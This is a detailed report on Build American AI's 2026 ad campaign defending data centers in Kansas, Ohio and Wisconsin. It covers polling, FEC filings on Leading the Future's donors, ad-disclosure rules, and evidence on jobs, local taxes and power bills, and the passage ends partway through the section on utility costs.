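# Build American AI's data center ad campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin before the 2026 midterms

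## What was launched, when, and why data centers had become an election issue

On 31 August 2026, nine weeks before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Build American AI announced a campaign to defend AI data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group planned to spend millions of dollars on the campaign and had about $50 million in cash. The campaign's message was that the United States should build the infrastructure it needs to lead the world in AI, while protecting families, communities and the environment.

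A data center is a building full of computers, used here mainly to train and run AI. ABC News, in *'Let Data Reign'* (2026), described the typical site as housing thousands of servers and needing a lot of land, electricity and cooling water, while employing few people long term for its size.

Build American AI began in October 2025. Axios described it in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose main backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates, and must report its donors. Build American AI is instead a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit that may do some political work and does not have to disclose its funders, as Transformer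 pointed out in *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. From the start it focused on issue ads, which argue for a policy or an industry without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate.

### The announcement

The group shared its plans first with Axios. The money would go to paid advertising, grassroots engagement, research, public education and "earned media" (unpaid press coverage), according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. Axios did not break the spending down by category, so even a firm total for the campaign would not show how much went to ads.

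There was no firm total for the campaign's cost. Build American AI held $50 million in cash, but the only figure for the campaign's own budget was "millions of dollars". Later coverage tended to conflate the two. Axios, in *Let data reign*, described $50 million that the group was ready to spend in defense of data centers, and Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, wrote that the group was spending tens of millions to win voters over. Neither gave a figure for spending in the three states. Build American AI might not have spent all of its $50 million, and it had other things to pay for, including its longer-running push for a national AI law.

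Build American AI held up Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for how states should handle data centers, though their approaches differed. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had been enthusiastic about data centers, and Georgia exempts them from some taxes. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had just turned against the industry, requiring companies to pay for their own infrastructure and pausing new grid approvals until an audit was done. The group told Axios that Abbott had struck the right balance by making companies pay for what they consume. It did not open the campaign by denying that data centers impose costs, but bet that voters would accept construction if the industry covered those costs, paid local taxes and left communities a choice.

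Axios and Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, both called the three starting states battlegrounds, and Moore noted that data centers had already come up in statewide races in all three. But Build American AI said it was focusing for now on issues, not specific races, and that the campaign would expand as legislatures drew up bills for their 2027 sessions, a timetable that runs well past election day. At the same time, it announced Building the Future, a new super PAC to support state and federal candidates who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not.

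### When the ads ran

The better-dated evidence suggests that the ads started before early October, the date given in some machine-written news summaries. NBC News reported on new ads from the group on 31 August, the day of the announcement. On 3 September Moore still described the spending as planned, but by 9 September Ecarma was writing that the group had focused its "most recent ad blitz" on Wisconsin, Kansas and Ohio.

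Ecarma linked to entries in Meta's public ad library, so his account is the closest thing to an ad record for these weeks. The ads he described urged people to sign a letter to Congress asking for a national AI plan, complained about AI rules that vary from state to state, or appealed to patriotism. The only ad he dated ran in August and concerned state AI rules. His article supports the claim that the group was advertising in the three states by early September, but it does not show when or in which state any particular data center ad ran.

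The *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, counted more than 15,000 broadcast airings of ads about data centers up to late August, worth $7.6 million. Build American AI does not appear among the top advertisers, who were mostly candidates and political committees attacking data centers or an opponent's support for them. But the count stops just before the campaign began and leaves out online advertising, where the group had been active.

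The group may have run a second wave of ads in October, which might explain the October date in the summaries, but no dated record confirms it. Meta's ad library lists when each political ad started, and television stations must keep public files on ads about national political issues, so those records might show whether it did.

### What people had against data centers

Researchers at Caltech listed strain on the electric grid as the main local concern, followed by cooling water, noise and air pollution. A very large new customer such as a data center may require new power plants and transmission lines, and if the utility spreads that expense across everyone it serves, households pay part of it. In Oneonta, New York, more than 700 residents signed a petition for a ban. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites a utility customer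 there who reported a bill of $250.13 in October 2025 and $528.57 in July 2026. The bills are from different seasons and don't show what caused the increase, but they help explain why a promise of cheap power for somebody else would be unpopular.

Data center operators in effect told the Caltech researchers' side of the debate that fears about water were overblown but concern about electricity was warranted. Axios reported in *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon had all signed President Trump's ratepayer-protection pledge, which commits companies to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects require.

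Concerns about water had already stopped projects. According to Caltech, Amazon withdrew from Project Blue in Tucson because of local concern about its cooling systems, and a project in Indiana failed for similar reasons. Land use and scale also mattered. Some sites are much larger than football stadiums and use more energy than small cities, according to Fortune (2026).

Tax breaks were another issue. Many states exempt servers and other equipment from sales tax, and they give up more revenue as the buildings get bigger. NationofChange reported that Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies, cites estimated losses of $2.5 billion in one year in Georgia, $1.6 billion in Virginia and $1 billion in Texas. Georgia was one of the states that Build American AI recommended as a model.

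### From local fights to campaign ads

Local disputes became campaign issues partly because developers kept proposing new projects. According to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026), William Lawrence, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan, had not planned to talk about data centers, but developers proposed four in the district after he entered the race, and voters kept bringing them up. He won his primary. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium, or temporary ban, on the largest new data centers. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who had courted the industry for years, signed an order setting strict rules for it.

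AdImpact counted 42 different broadcast campaign ads about data centers from January to June, and 55 in July and August. Democrats accounted for about 73% of the spending and Republicans for about 26%, though Republicans were catching up with their own attacks. Both parties linked data centers to the cost of living. In Florida, a committee supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor, paid over $2.5 million to air an ad in which he promised to protect families from data centers that push up utility rates, according to MPR News (2026).

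By the end of August, data centers stood only 43rd of 78 issues in AdImpact's ranking, with 0.25% of issue-tagged spending, although reporters were already calling the backlash against them a defining issue of the election. On 31 October, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported a much larger total in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*. The two figures may not count the same things, so the gap between them is a poor measure of growth, but spending almost certainly rose.

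### What the polls measured

Just before the campaign, between 16 June and 19 July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,320 adult US citizens (margin of error ±3.5 percentage points). In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), the center reported that 61% opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in February and March. Support fell from 21% to 14%.

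| Group | Opposed to new data centers in their area, June–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| All adults surveyed | 61% |
| Democrats | 69% |
| Republicans | 54% |
| Independents | 53% |
| Under 30 | 70% |
| 65 and older | 57% |

The detailed results were worse than the overall figure for a group hoping to change minds. About 44% of respondents strongly opposed local data center construction. A quarter neither supported nor opposed it, and they were presumably the easiest to persuade, but their share had fallen from close to 30% in the spring. The share of supporters had also fallen.

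Other pollsters found higher opposition earlier. In early March, about seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed a data center in their area and 27% were in favor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Annenberg found 49% opposed in roughly the same weeks. The gap is probably due to the many Annenberg respondents who said they neither supported nor opposed construction, since Gallup's answers for and against add up to nearly everyone. The level of opposition therefore depends a good deal on how the pollster asks, so Annenberg's 12-point rise, which comes from repeating a question, is more informative than either level.

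A longer polling series shows the same decline in support. Change Research (2026) reported that 65% of voters supported building data centers across the country and 14% opposed it in March 2025. By April 2026, about 36% were in favor and 53% against. The question concerned construction nationwide, not at a nearby site.

Annenberg's results show that opinion of data centers shifted over four months in 2026, while general dislike of AI did not. The share of Americans expecting AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years was 39%, against 42% in the spring, a difference too small to be meaningful. Heavy users of AI were much less gloomy about the technology than people who never used it, yet 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of nonusers. *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (Axios, 2026) reported that data centers had become a proxy for feelings about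 AI more broadly. Those feelings may well be part of the background, but Annenberg's results make them hard to accept as the explanation for the 2026 rise in opposition. An advertiser who made people like AI more would not necessarily have made them like data centers more.

Only 8% of Americans who opposed data centers lived near one, according to a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners that Fortune (2026) covered in June.

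### "Let Data Reign"

On the morning of the announcement, Trump wrote on social media that communities that did not want data centers would end up "backwards and poor", and that those wanting to be rich, with lower taxes and plenty of jobs, should "let Data Reign". He warned against killing the "Golden Goose" and said that China could not be happier with the opposition to data centers.

Trump had been making this argument for weeks, but Fortune observed on 20 August that nobody in a competitive midterm race was using it. Republican candidates were turning against data centers instead. Chuck Gray had just won a House primary in Wyoming after promising to stop them, and the party's Senate campaign committee had warned AI companies in a memo that the backlash could lose it the seat in Ohio. Republicans who were attacking data centers now had to explain why they disagreed with the president.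 Democrats were accusing other Republicans of being too friendly to data centers, and Trump's post had just confirmed the accusation in capital letters. Annenberg's figures put 54% of Republicans among the people he was telling to get over it. Axios reported frustration among his own followers and judged that the post risked preventing Republicans in key states from distancing themselves from data centers, which they had spent weeks preparing to do.

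Vice President JD Vance softened the message within hours. He told reporters that companies that build data centers have to build power plants along with them, and he attributed perhaps 99% of the backlash to places where a data center meant higher utility bills. The Milltown figure suggests that opposition is wider than that, although higher power prices can affect people who live far from any data center.

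Build American AI's pitch was closer to Vance's than to Trump's. The group contradicted the president on Texas, recommending Abbott's approach to everybody else after Trump had called the state's turn against data centers a mistake. Voters who heard about both on the same Monday may not have noticed the difference. By 21 October Trump had moved some way toward the group's position, saying that data center companies should pay local communities a "dividend" to win their support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Donald Trump says data centre companies should pay communities a ‘dividend’*).

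## Who paid for the campaign, and what the public can find out

Build American AI, a nonprofit, can keep the sources of its $50 million private, but Leading the Future, a super PAC, has to name its donors in regular reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. Most of what the public knows about the money comes from those reports, which cover the super PAC in detail but include very little about Build American AI.

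### Leading the Future's donors

Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from one venture capital firm and one married couple. Leading the Future's *Itemized Receipts* (2026), which cover August to December 2025, list $25 million received on 22 August from a company belonging to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. The only other contributor that year was the AI search company Perplexity, which gave $100,000. a16z gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026, according to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), bringing total contributions to $75.1 million.

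On each date when the firm gave $25 million, the committee also listed $12.5 million from Andreessen and $12.5 million from Horowitz. These entries repeat the firm's gifts, because a political committee that receives money from a partnership must also credit it to the individual partners. Leading the Future marked the founders' entries as a "partnership attribution" and counted each $25 million only once in its subtotals. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) avoids the duplication by crediting $25 million to each founder and nothing to the firm.

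Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the software company Palantir, is often listed among the super PAC's backers, but the recorded gift was small and went to an affiliate. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that Lonsdale Enterprises gave $250,000 to American Mission, the network's super PAC for Republicans. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, its super PAC for Democrats. Including those two gifts, outside donors had given the network's federal super PACs about $75.9 million, 99% of it from a16z and the Brockmans.

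According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Brockmans committed $50 million, twice what the filings show. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had told OpenAI staff there were no plans to give the other half, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". Both Brockmans gave as individuals, and neither filing lists OpenAI as a contributor.

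No new money replaced the missing half. Leading the Future reported no donations for July to September 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Its total had stayed at $75.1 million since February.

### Why the published totals disagree

Published totals for the network range from about $50 million to more than $140 million. Some are the network's own claims, reported by NOTUS and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Others come from FEC data, including those on Citation Needed's campaign spending tracker page *Leading the Future* and the one Koltai (2026) gave the day before the election in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

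| Published | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, NOTUS | $50.3 million | Leading the Future's receipts in 2025, with interest |
| January 2026, NOTUS | $125 million | The network's own figure for its super PACs and nonprofits in the second half of 2025 |
| April 2026, Axios | More than $140 million | The network's own figure to date |
| June 2026, Transformer | $75.54 million | Leading the Future's receipts to 31 March, with interest |
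| September 2026, Ecarma | $75.1 million | Contributions to Leading the Future, without interest |
| Autumn 2026, Citation Needed | $80.8 million | Leading the Future and its affiliates, probably with $5 million counted twice |
| November 2026, Koltai | $125 million | Contributions to Leading the Future, probably with a16z's $50 million counted twice |

There is no sign of a large late donation behind the rise from $75.1 million in September to $125 million in November. Koltai, citing FEC data, attributed the $125 million to the Brockmans, a16z and a16z's founders. That is exactly the sum of $25 million from the Brockmans, $50 million from the firm and $50 million from its founders. But the firm's $50 million and the founders' $50 million are the same money, so the correct total for those donors is $75 million.

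The network had claimed the same $125 million in January, but the match is a coincidence, because that figure included nonprofits, whose income the FEC does not track. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) used the super PACs' filings to put their combined cash at $49.6 million on 1 January, while the network said it had $70 million. If the network was right, about $20 million sat in accounts that the FEC does not track, probably Build American AI's.

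Cash in other accounts does not explain the whole gap. The network may also have been counting money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Its claimed total rose by about $15 million between January and April, from $125 million to "more than $140 million", although a16z alone paid in $25 million during that time. That makes sense if the January total already included a16z's second gift. It may also have included the Brockmans' second $25 million, which never came.

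Citation Needed's $80.8 million figure seems to count $5 million twice, first when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when that super PAC passed it to Think Big. Citation Needed adds $5.5 million for Think Big to Leading the Future's total. According to NOTUS, Think Big raised $5.5 million in 2025, $5 million of it from Leading the Future and the rest from Conway.

### Where the money went

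Leading the Future mostly gives its money to other committees. It gave Think Big and American Mission $5 million each on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million each on 24 February 2026. It gave them a further $10 million each in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), bringing the total to $20 million for each party's super PAC. Leading the Future also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, in March. By the election, the network had put $37.6 million into 50 races, according to Citation Needed.

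None of that money was for Build American AI's data center campaign. The two reports show only one payment from Leading the Future to the nonprofit, $500,000 on 9 October 2025, listed on the last page of the 2025 filing as a "donation". Leading the Future gave the nonprofit nothing in the first quarter of 2026. NOTUS's account of the 2025 filing can be read as saying that Build American AI got $5 million, like the two super PACs, but the filing clearly lists $500,000.

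Leading the Future may have given Build American AI more money later. Koltai put the committee's total disbursements at about $52 million by early November. The transfers above come to $43.5 million, and running costs through March add about $0.9 million, which leaves roughly $7.6 million. The committee must have paid out nearly all of that after June, judging by its cash balance. Its third-quarter report, which should list the recipients, is the first place to check for another donation to Build American AI.

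FEC reports also show who gave money more clearly than who finally received it. About three quarters of Leading the Future's running costs up to March, some $665,000, went to a single consultancy, Prusik Partners, for management advice, legal fees, travel and website work. More seriously, Birnbaum (2026) reported that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, had accused its affiliates Think Big and American Mission of hiding who they paid by putting over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. This is an allegation in a complaint to the FEC, not a finding.

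### Is Build American AI "funded by AI billionaires"?

Critics describe the nonprofit as a billionaires' project. Moore called it a dark money group backed by Andreessen and OpenAI's president, and Ecarma wrote that "tech oligarchs" were behind it. This is well documented for the $500,000 that Leading the Future donated. Its only contributors at the time were a16z, the Brockmans and Perplexity, and Perplexity's share was 0.2%.

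But $500,000 is only 1% of Build American AI's $50 million, and the group has probably raised more than that. In 2025 a person familiar with its plans told Axios that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. If it did, and still had $50 million in August, it had raised at least $60 million in less than a year.

The evidence that the same donors supplied the rest is circumstantial but fairly strong. The network included its nonprofits when it announced how much it had raised, so its leaders evidently see them all as one operation with the same supporters. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, the co-heads of Leading the Future, described Build American AI's plans to Axios when it launched. Leading the Future's donors had already shown they would spend tens of millions of dollars on this agenda, and they could have given directly to the nonprofit without the donations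 appearing in FEC records.

Anyone else could also have given anonymously. Companies that build data centers, supply them with chips or sell them electricity all had reasons to pay for these ads, and some had better reasons than the super PAC's known donors to hide their names. Build American AI is tied to AI billionaires, but only $500,000 of its money is known to have come from them. It is a reasonable guess that they also provided the remaining tens of millions.

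### Who runs it

Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, was a policy adviser to Ajit Pai, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, and then vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm. He is also a director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy nonprofit that the watchdog Energy and Policy Institute has traced to the Koch political network. Moore also reported that a construction trade group paid Leamer's consulting firm over $150,000 in 2024. Builders gain from data centers, but the payment predates Build American AI and is not evidence of who funds it.

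Leamer has also led the Digital First Project, a technology policy group. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* examined that work and reported that Leamer's former employer, Targeted Victory, had set up a nonprofit called American Resolve, which appeared to be a channel for funding Targeted Victory itself. This does not show that Build American AI works the same way.

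According to Ecarma, a Republican operative and one from Democratic circles run Build American AI together. Leamer fits the description of the Republican, but it is unclear who the Democrat is. Ecarma may have meant Moffatt and Vlasto, who run the super PAC together and have spoken for the nonprofit. In that case, Leamer would have no Democratic counterpart and would effectively work for the two of them. The group has to list its officers and directors on its tax return, which would settle the question.

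### One television ad under three sets of rules

Whether the public learns anything about an ad depends on what the ad says and when and where it runs. Suppose Build American AI bought time on an Ohio television station in October 2026, a few weeks before the state's Senate election.

In the first version, the ad praises data centers and mentions no candidate, so the group does not have to report anything to the FEC. But if the ad addresses a national legislative issue, for example by calling on Congress to pass an AI law, federal communications law requires the station to add a record to its public file, normally within about a day. Anyone can read the file on the FCC's website. The record lists the buyer's name, its chief executives or directors, the issue, the price and the times the ad ran. If the ad only praised a local project and raised no national issue, the station might have to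 list the group's leaders but not the price. In either case, the station does not have to ask who the group's donors are.

This version is the closest to the issue campaign that Build American AI announced, so the stations' files are the best source for what the group spent on television in each state. The files do not cover ads on Facebook or YouTube.

The second version of the ad adds a sentence about one of the Senate candidates, perhaps thanking the candidate for supporting American technology, but does not ask for a vote. Federal law treats this as an "electioneering communication" if it runs on broadcast, cable or satellite within 60 days of a general election and can reach at least 50,000 people in the state. In 2026 that period began on 4 September. Once the group has spent more than $10,000 on such ads in a year, it must notify the FEC within 24 hours of the ad's airing. The station's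 file must also name the candidate.

The notice is a short form. In its *24 Hour Notice of Disbursements/Obligations for Electioneering Communications* (2024), Building America's Future, an unrelated group, had to give its name and address, the period covered, the person who keeps its records, the amounts spent and the candidates mentioned. A group has to name donors only if they gave at least $1,000 to pay for electioneering ads. Someone who gives $10 million to support the group's work in general can stay anonymous.

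NOTUS wrote in January that nonprofits whose ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" only have to file an annual disclosure with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). That is true of online ads all year, and of television and radio ads for most of it. But in the last 60 days before an election, when this campaign was running, a federal rule requires more disclosure for television and radio ads that name a candidate for federal office. If the ad named a candidate for governor, what the group had to report would depend on state law, and governors' races mattered more than Senate races in Wisconsin and Kansas.

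In the third version, the ad ends by asking viewers to vote for the candidate, which makes it an independent expenditure. Up to 14 October, the group would have had to report it to the FEC within 48 hours of spending $10,000 on the race. After that date, the deadline was 24 hours and the threshold $1,000. The report lists how much the group spent, whom it paid, and which candidate it supported or opposed. The donor rule is somewhat broader than for the second version. Since a court ruling in 2018, a nonprofit has to name people who gave it more than $200 to influence federal elections, but not those who gave for its general purposes. Electing candidates may not be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity. If it became the group's main activity, the FEC could require the group to register as a political committee and name its donors, as super PACs must.

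The same tax return covers all three versions of the campaign. Form 990, which nonprofits must make public, lists a group's total income and spending, its highest salaries and its largest contractors. The public version doesn't name donors, and since 2020 groups of this type have not had to name them to the IRS either. If Build American AI uses the calendar year, its return for 2026 is due in May 2027, or with the usual extension in November 2027, a year after the midterms.

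### Building the Future

Building the Future is a super PAC, but voters did not find out before the election who was paying for it. The committee reported raising and spending nothing up to 30 September 2026. In mid-October it started buying ads for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Hashim and Irwin noticed a purchase of about $400,000 and concluded that the committee must have raised money after September.

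By 1 December, Transformer's tracker showed $2.51 million in independent expenditures, all supporting Graham, and still no receipts. Citation Needed lists the committee among those that draw on money from a16z and the Brockmans. That is plausible, but no donation in the tracker supports it yet.

The delay arises because a super PAC must disclose its spending on candidates within a day or two but names its donors only in periodic reports. The last report before the election covered the period up to 14 October. A committee that took its first donation on 15 October could spend it all on ads and not identify the donor until its post-election report, due on 3 December. Building the Future's report, due a month after South Carolina voted, should show who paid for its ads.

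The committee has no recorded spending on federal races in Kansas, Ohio or Wisconsin. This is consistent with Build American AI's statement that its campaign there was about issues, but the FEC figures don't include any spending on candidates for state office.

### Donor privacy and "dark money"

American law protects donors' anonymity because disclosure can expose them to retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced violence. In 2021 the court relied on the same principle to strike down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. Defenders of privacy argue that people should be able to support an unpopular cause without inviting harassment. Data centers were such a cause by the summer of 2026.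 These defenders also argue that an argument is no less true when a rich person pays to broadcast it.

Critics reply that people judge an argument partly by who is making it. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that freed corporations to spend on elections, when eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules. According to Moore, OpenAI was planning a $15 billion data center in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Somebody there who saw an ad about the benefits of data centers might reasonably want to know whether OpenAI's president had helped pay for it. Citation Needed also objects that passing money through several committees and a nonprofit obscures its source, even when some of the filings are public.

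Groups on both sides of the data center fight use rules that let them keep donors secret. Fox News covered a complaint that this secrecy also benefits environmental groups opposing data centers. It reported that three funds on that side had received over $13 million, though it was unclear whether the donors meant the money for fighting data centers. Public First Action, the main rival of Build American AI's network on AI regulation, is also a 501(c)(4). The public knows about Anthropic's $40 million in support for the group because Anthropic announced the gifts.

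The privacy argument is strongest for small donors whom publicity could ruin, and Build American AI's known supporters are not in that position. A nonprofit with $50 million in the bank less than a year after its launch probably has a few very large donors. But publicity can deter even the very rich. Brockman's donations to the super PAC were public and became a distraction at OpenAI, and the second $25 million never came. Defenders of donor privacy would call that a chilling effect on political speech, while critics would call it accountability and add that Brockman could have avoided the publicity by giving the money to Build American AI.

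## What the ads said about jobs, taxes and power bills, and whether it was true

Build American AI said that data centers bring good jobs. It was more careful about taxes and power bills, mostly arguing that companies should pay their own way and that communities should benefit. Some of its allies said that this was already happening. Evidence that households are paying for data centers counts against the allies' claim and, if anything, supports the group's argument.

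### The wording on record

The group began one social media post, which Ecarma quoted, with "Data centers are not evil." It called them "job providers" and pointed out that they power the technology people were using to read the post. In another, it wrote that the men and women who build infrastructure deserved applause and that "their jobs are not temporary". In a third, it accused the industry's critics of "betting against America".

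The group's paid Facebook ads dealt less directly with data centers. Many promoted a letter to Congress that called for "investment in grid capacity and chipmaking". Others used stock photographs of young Black professionals, attacked Wall Street elitism and promoted AI as a way to "a more inclusive economy". A web page for that appeal used a picture that the image library sells under the keywords "Corporate, black man and smile".

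Anyone who signed the letter presumably also gave the group their contact details. Before the three-state campaign, Build American AI had spent more than half a million dollars on ads that collected contact details from between 500,000 and a million people, according to *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026). It had also enlisted influencers in the spring to promote data centers, mainly as part of a race with China.

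Build American AI stated the campaign's message most clearly at the launch, when a representative told Bloomberg in a statement that driving investment away "will cost Americans good-paying jobs" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*).

| Wording | Where it appeared | Connection to the three-state campaign |
|---|---|---|
| "Data centers are not evil" | Social media post | General post |
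| "Their jobs are not temporary" | Social media post | General post |
| Sign a letter asking Congress for a national AI plan | Facebook ads | The group was advertising in the three states, but Ecarma does not tie these ads to any of them |
| "A more inclusive economy", with stock photographs | Facebook ads and a web page | General ads |
| Losing investment "will cost Americans good-paying jobs" | Statement to the press | The campaign's message, but not an ad |
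| Data centers "must benefit communities first" | Launch announcement | The campaign's message, but not an ad |

Meta's ad library keeps the image or video of each political ad and records roughly where people saw it. Those records could show which of the Facebook ads reached Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and how long the videos ran.

### Jobs

Data centers take many workers to build but few to run. A finished data center employs 157 permanent workers on average, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*. Ecarma put the number at under 200 even for large sites. He objected to the "not temporary" post because most of the direct jobs are in construction and end when the building is finished.

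The post can be read more charitably, since an electrician who finishes one data center can move on to the next. CoStar News' *Developers, tech billionaires seek to turn tide of data center resistance* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center count of more than 1,500 projects in planning nationwide. The investor Gavin Baker made a similar argument in a six-part defense of data centers that Axios summarized, pointing to the demand for electricians, plumbers, welders and heating and cooling technicians. The work is steady as long as companies keep building, but the crews will leave a town that hosts a single site once it is finished.

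Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, provides the most detailed evidence on whole counties. They linked about 770 US data centers to federal records of county employment and wages, as they explained in the trade magazine Site Selection. Companies may choose counties that are already growing, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so Bahar and Wright used a method called synthetic control. They compared each county that got a data center with a weighted average of counties that had none, choosing the weights so that the average tracked the real county before the data center arrived. The estimated effect is the gap between the county and that average afterward.

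In the spring of 2026 they estimated that, six years after a county's first data center, total private employment was 4% to 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, construction employment 11% higher and information-sector employment 22% higher. For the median county, that meant about 4,400 extra private-sector jobs, including about 700 in construction and 500 in information.

These results are far better for the industry than 157 workers per building would suggest. They also give the "not temporary" post some support, since construction employment was still higher after six years. But the estimates start from a county's first data center, so they presumably include the effects of any later ones. More than 3,000 of the 4,400 jobs were in neither construction nor information, and it is not obvious how buildings with so few staff could have created them. Spending by construction crews and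 local governments might explain some, as might growth that would have happened anyway and that the comparison counties failed to capture. Only counties whose first data center arrived by about 2020 can have a six-year result, so the study describes older sites better than the giant AI campuses that voters were arguing about. The percentages are also provisional, as Brookings has revised its findings on employment, wages and home prices to reflect a larger sample.

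The extra information jobs do not necessarily mean that a data center attracts a local technology industry. A follow-up note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), attributed the growth in data processing and hosting jobs to the operator's own staff, not to other firms setting up nearby.

A second study, the May 2026 working paper *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found similar effects on employment using a different method. It relies on the fact that data centers need to be near long-distance fiber-optic cables. Terrain and old railroad routes influenced where those cables went, and neither should have much to do with how a county's economy is doing today. Counties that gained data centers for this reason also gained jobs overall and in construction. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but when Bahar and Wright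 tried a related technique, it also showed effects in industries where there should have been none. They used it only to check whether the effect was positive or negative.

Job forecasts that developers present to a town deserve less trust than either study if they use a multiplier, which adds a certain number of jobs elsewhere for each job at the data center. Hicks objects in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that multipliers measure gross effects, not net ones. If a data center hires an electrician away from a hospital project, the forecast includes the new job but doesn't subtract the one left vacant.

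Build American AI was probably right that data centers add jobs to the counties that host them, but it was wrong to suggest that most of the direct jobs last. How much a town gains may depend on the deal it negotiates. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) found in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* that the usual fast and secretive deal brings short-term construction work and revenue but little lasting benefit. They also argued that competition for large sites, permits and grid access has given local governments more leverage to ask for better terms.

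### Local taxes

Trump had promised communities "far lower taxes", while Build American AI spoke more modestly of local tax revenue. Baker's example was Quincy, Washington, where he said data centers account for more than half of the property-tax base. The argument is that data centers' buildings and machines are worth a great deal, while the few people who work there add little to the demand for schools and roads. Quincy could use the revenue to lower its tax rate or to spend more, but Baker's figure doesn't show which it did.

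This is a serious argument for a town short of money. Jackson and Totoni interviewed a candidate for the Indiana legislature who recalled officials asking opponents of a data center whether they would prefer to cut the fire department or the police. The city council voted the project down anyway.

The rebuttal to the ads starts with sales-tax exemptions for data centers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, citing Good Jobs First, half of the 20 states that disclose the cost of their data center subsidies lose more than $100 million a year. Thirty-six states have such programs, but only 11 publish the names of the companies that benefit. In the other 25, voters have little chance of checking whether a particular project was a good deal.

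Baker argued that property-tax revenue could outweigh the sales-tax exemptions. That may be true in places, but property tax mainly funds counties, towns and schools, while most sales tax goes to the state. A county with several data centers can therefore gain much more than it loses, while taxpayers in the rest of the state cover the lost sales tax.

How much the state loses also depends on whether the company would have built there without the exemption. If it would have, as critics suspect, the state loses the full amount of the exemption, but if the exemption decided the matter, the state gave up only revenue it would never have received. The answer probably varies from project to project, though both sides tend to assume the one that suits them.

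Even the property tax isn't guaranteed. In Hillsboro, Oregon, opponents sued the city over tax breaks that in some cases exempt data centers from property taxes for 25 years, according to OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026). The Quincy argument largely fails in a town that has agreed to such exemptions.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

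A new data center can raise other customers' bills by requiring power plants and grid upgrades, and by pushing up the wholesale price that utilities pay for electricity.

When a utility builds a power plant to serve a data center, state regulators usually decide how to divide the cost among households, businesses and the data center. They may get little outside help in judging whether the split is fair. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) explains that utilities ask regulators to keep their data center contracts confidential, and that technology companies have repeatedly told regulators they might invest elsewhere if rates were unfavorable.

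Grid upgrades are the best-documented problem. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, reviewed utilities' filings in seven states served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 Mid-Atlantic and Ohio Valley states and Washington, DC. He identified 130 projects to connect data centers directly to the high-voltage network. In over 95% of them, local people paid the full connection cost through their electricity bills, for a total of $4.3 billion, according to UCS's *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs*. *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills. We Have the Receipts* (Jacobs, 2025) lists Ohio among the seven states.

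The rules allowed this. Utilities normally spread the cost of local transmission among all their customers, which made sense when no single customer needed as much power as a small city. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that Jacobs called this a "regulatory gap" and wanted regulators to assign the costs to the customer that caused them, or to a special class of such customers.

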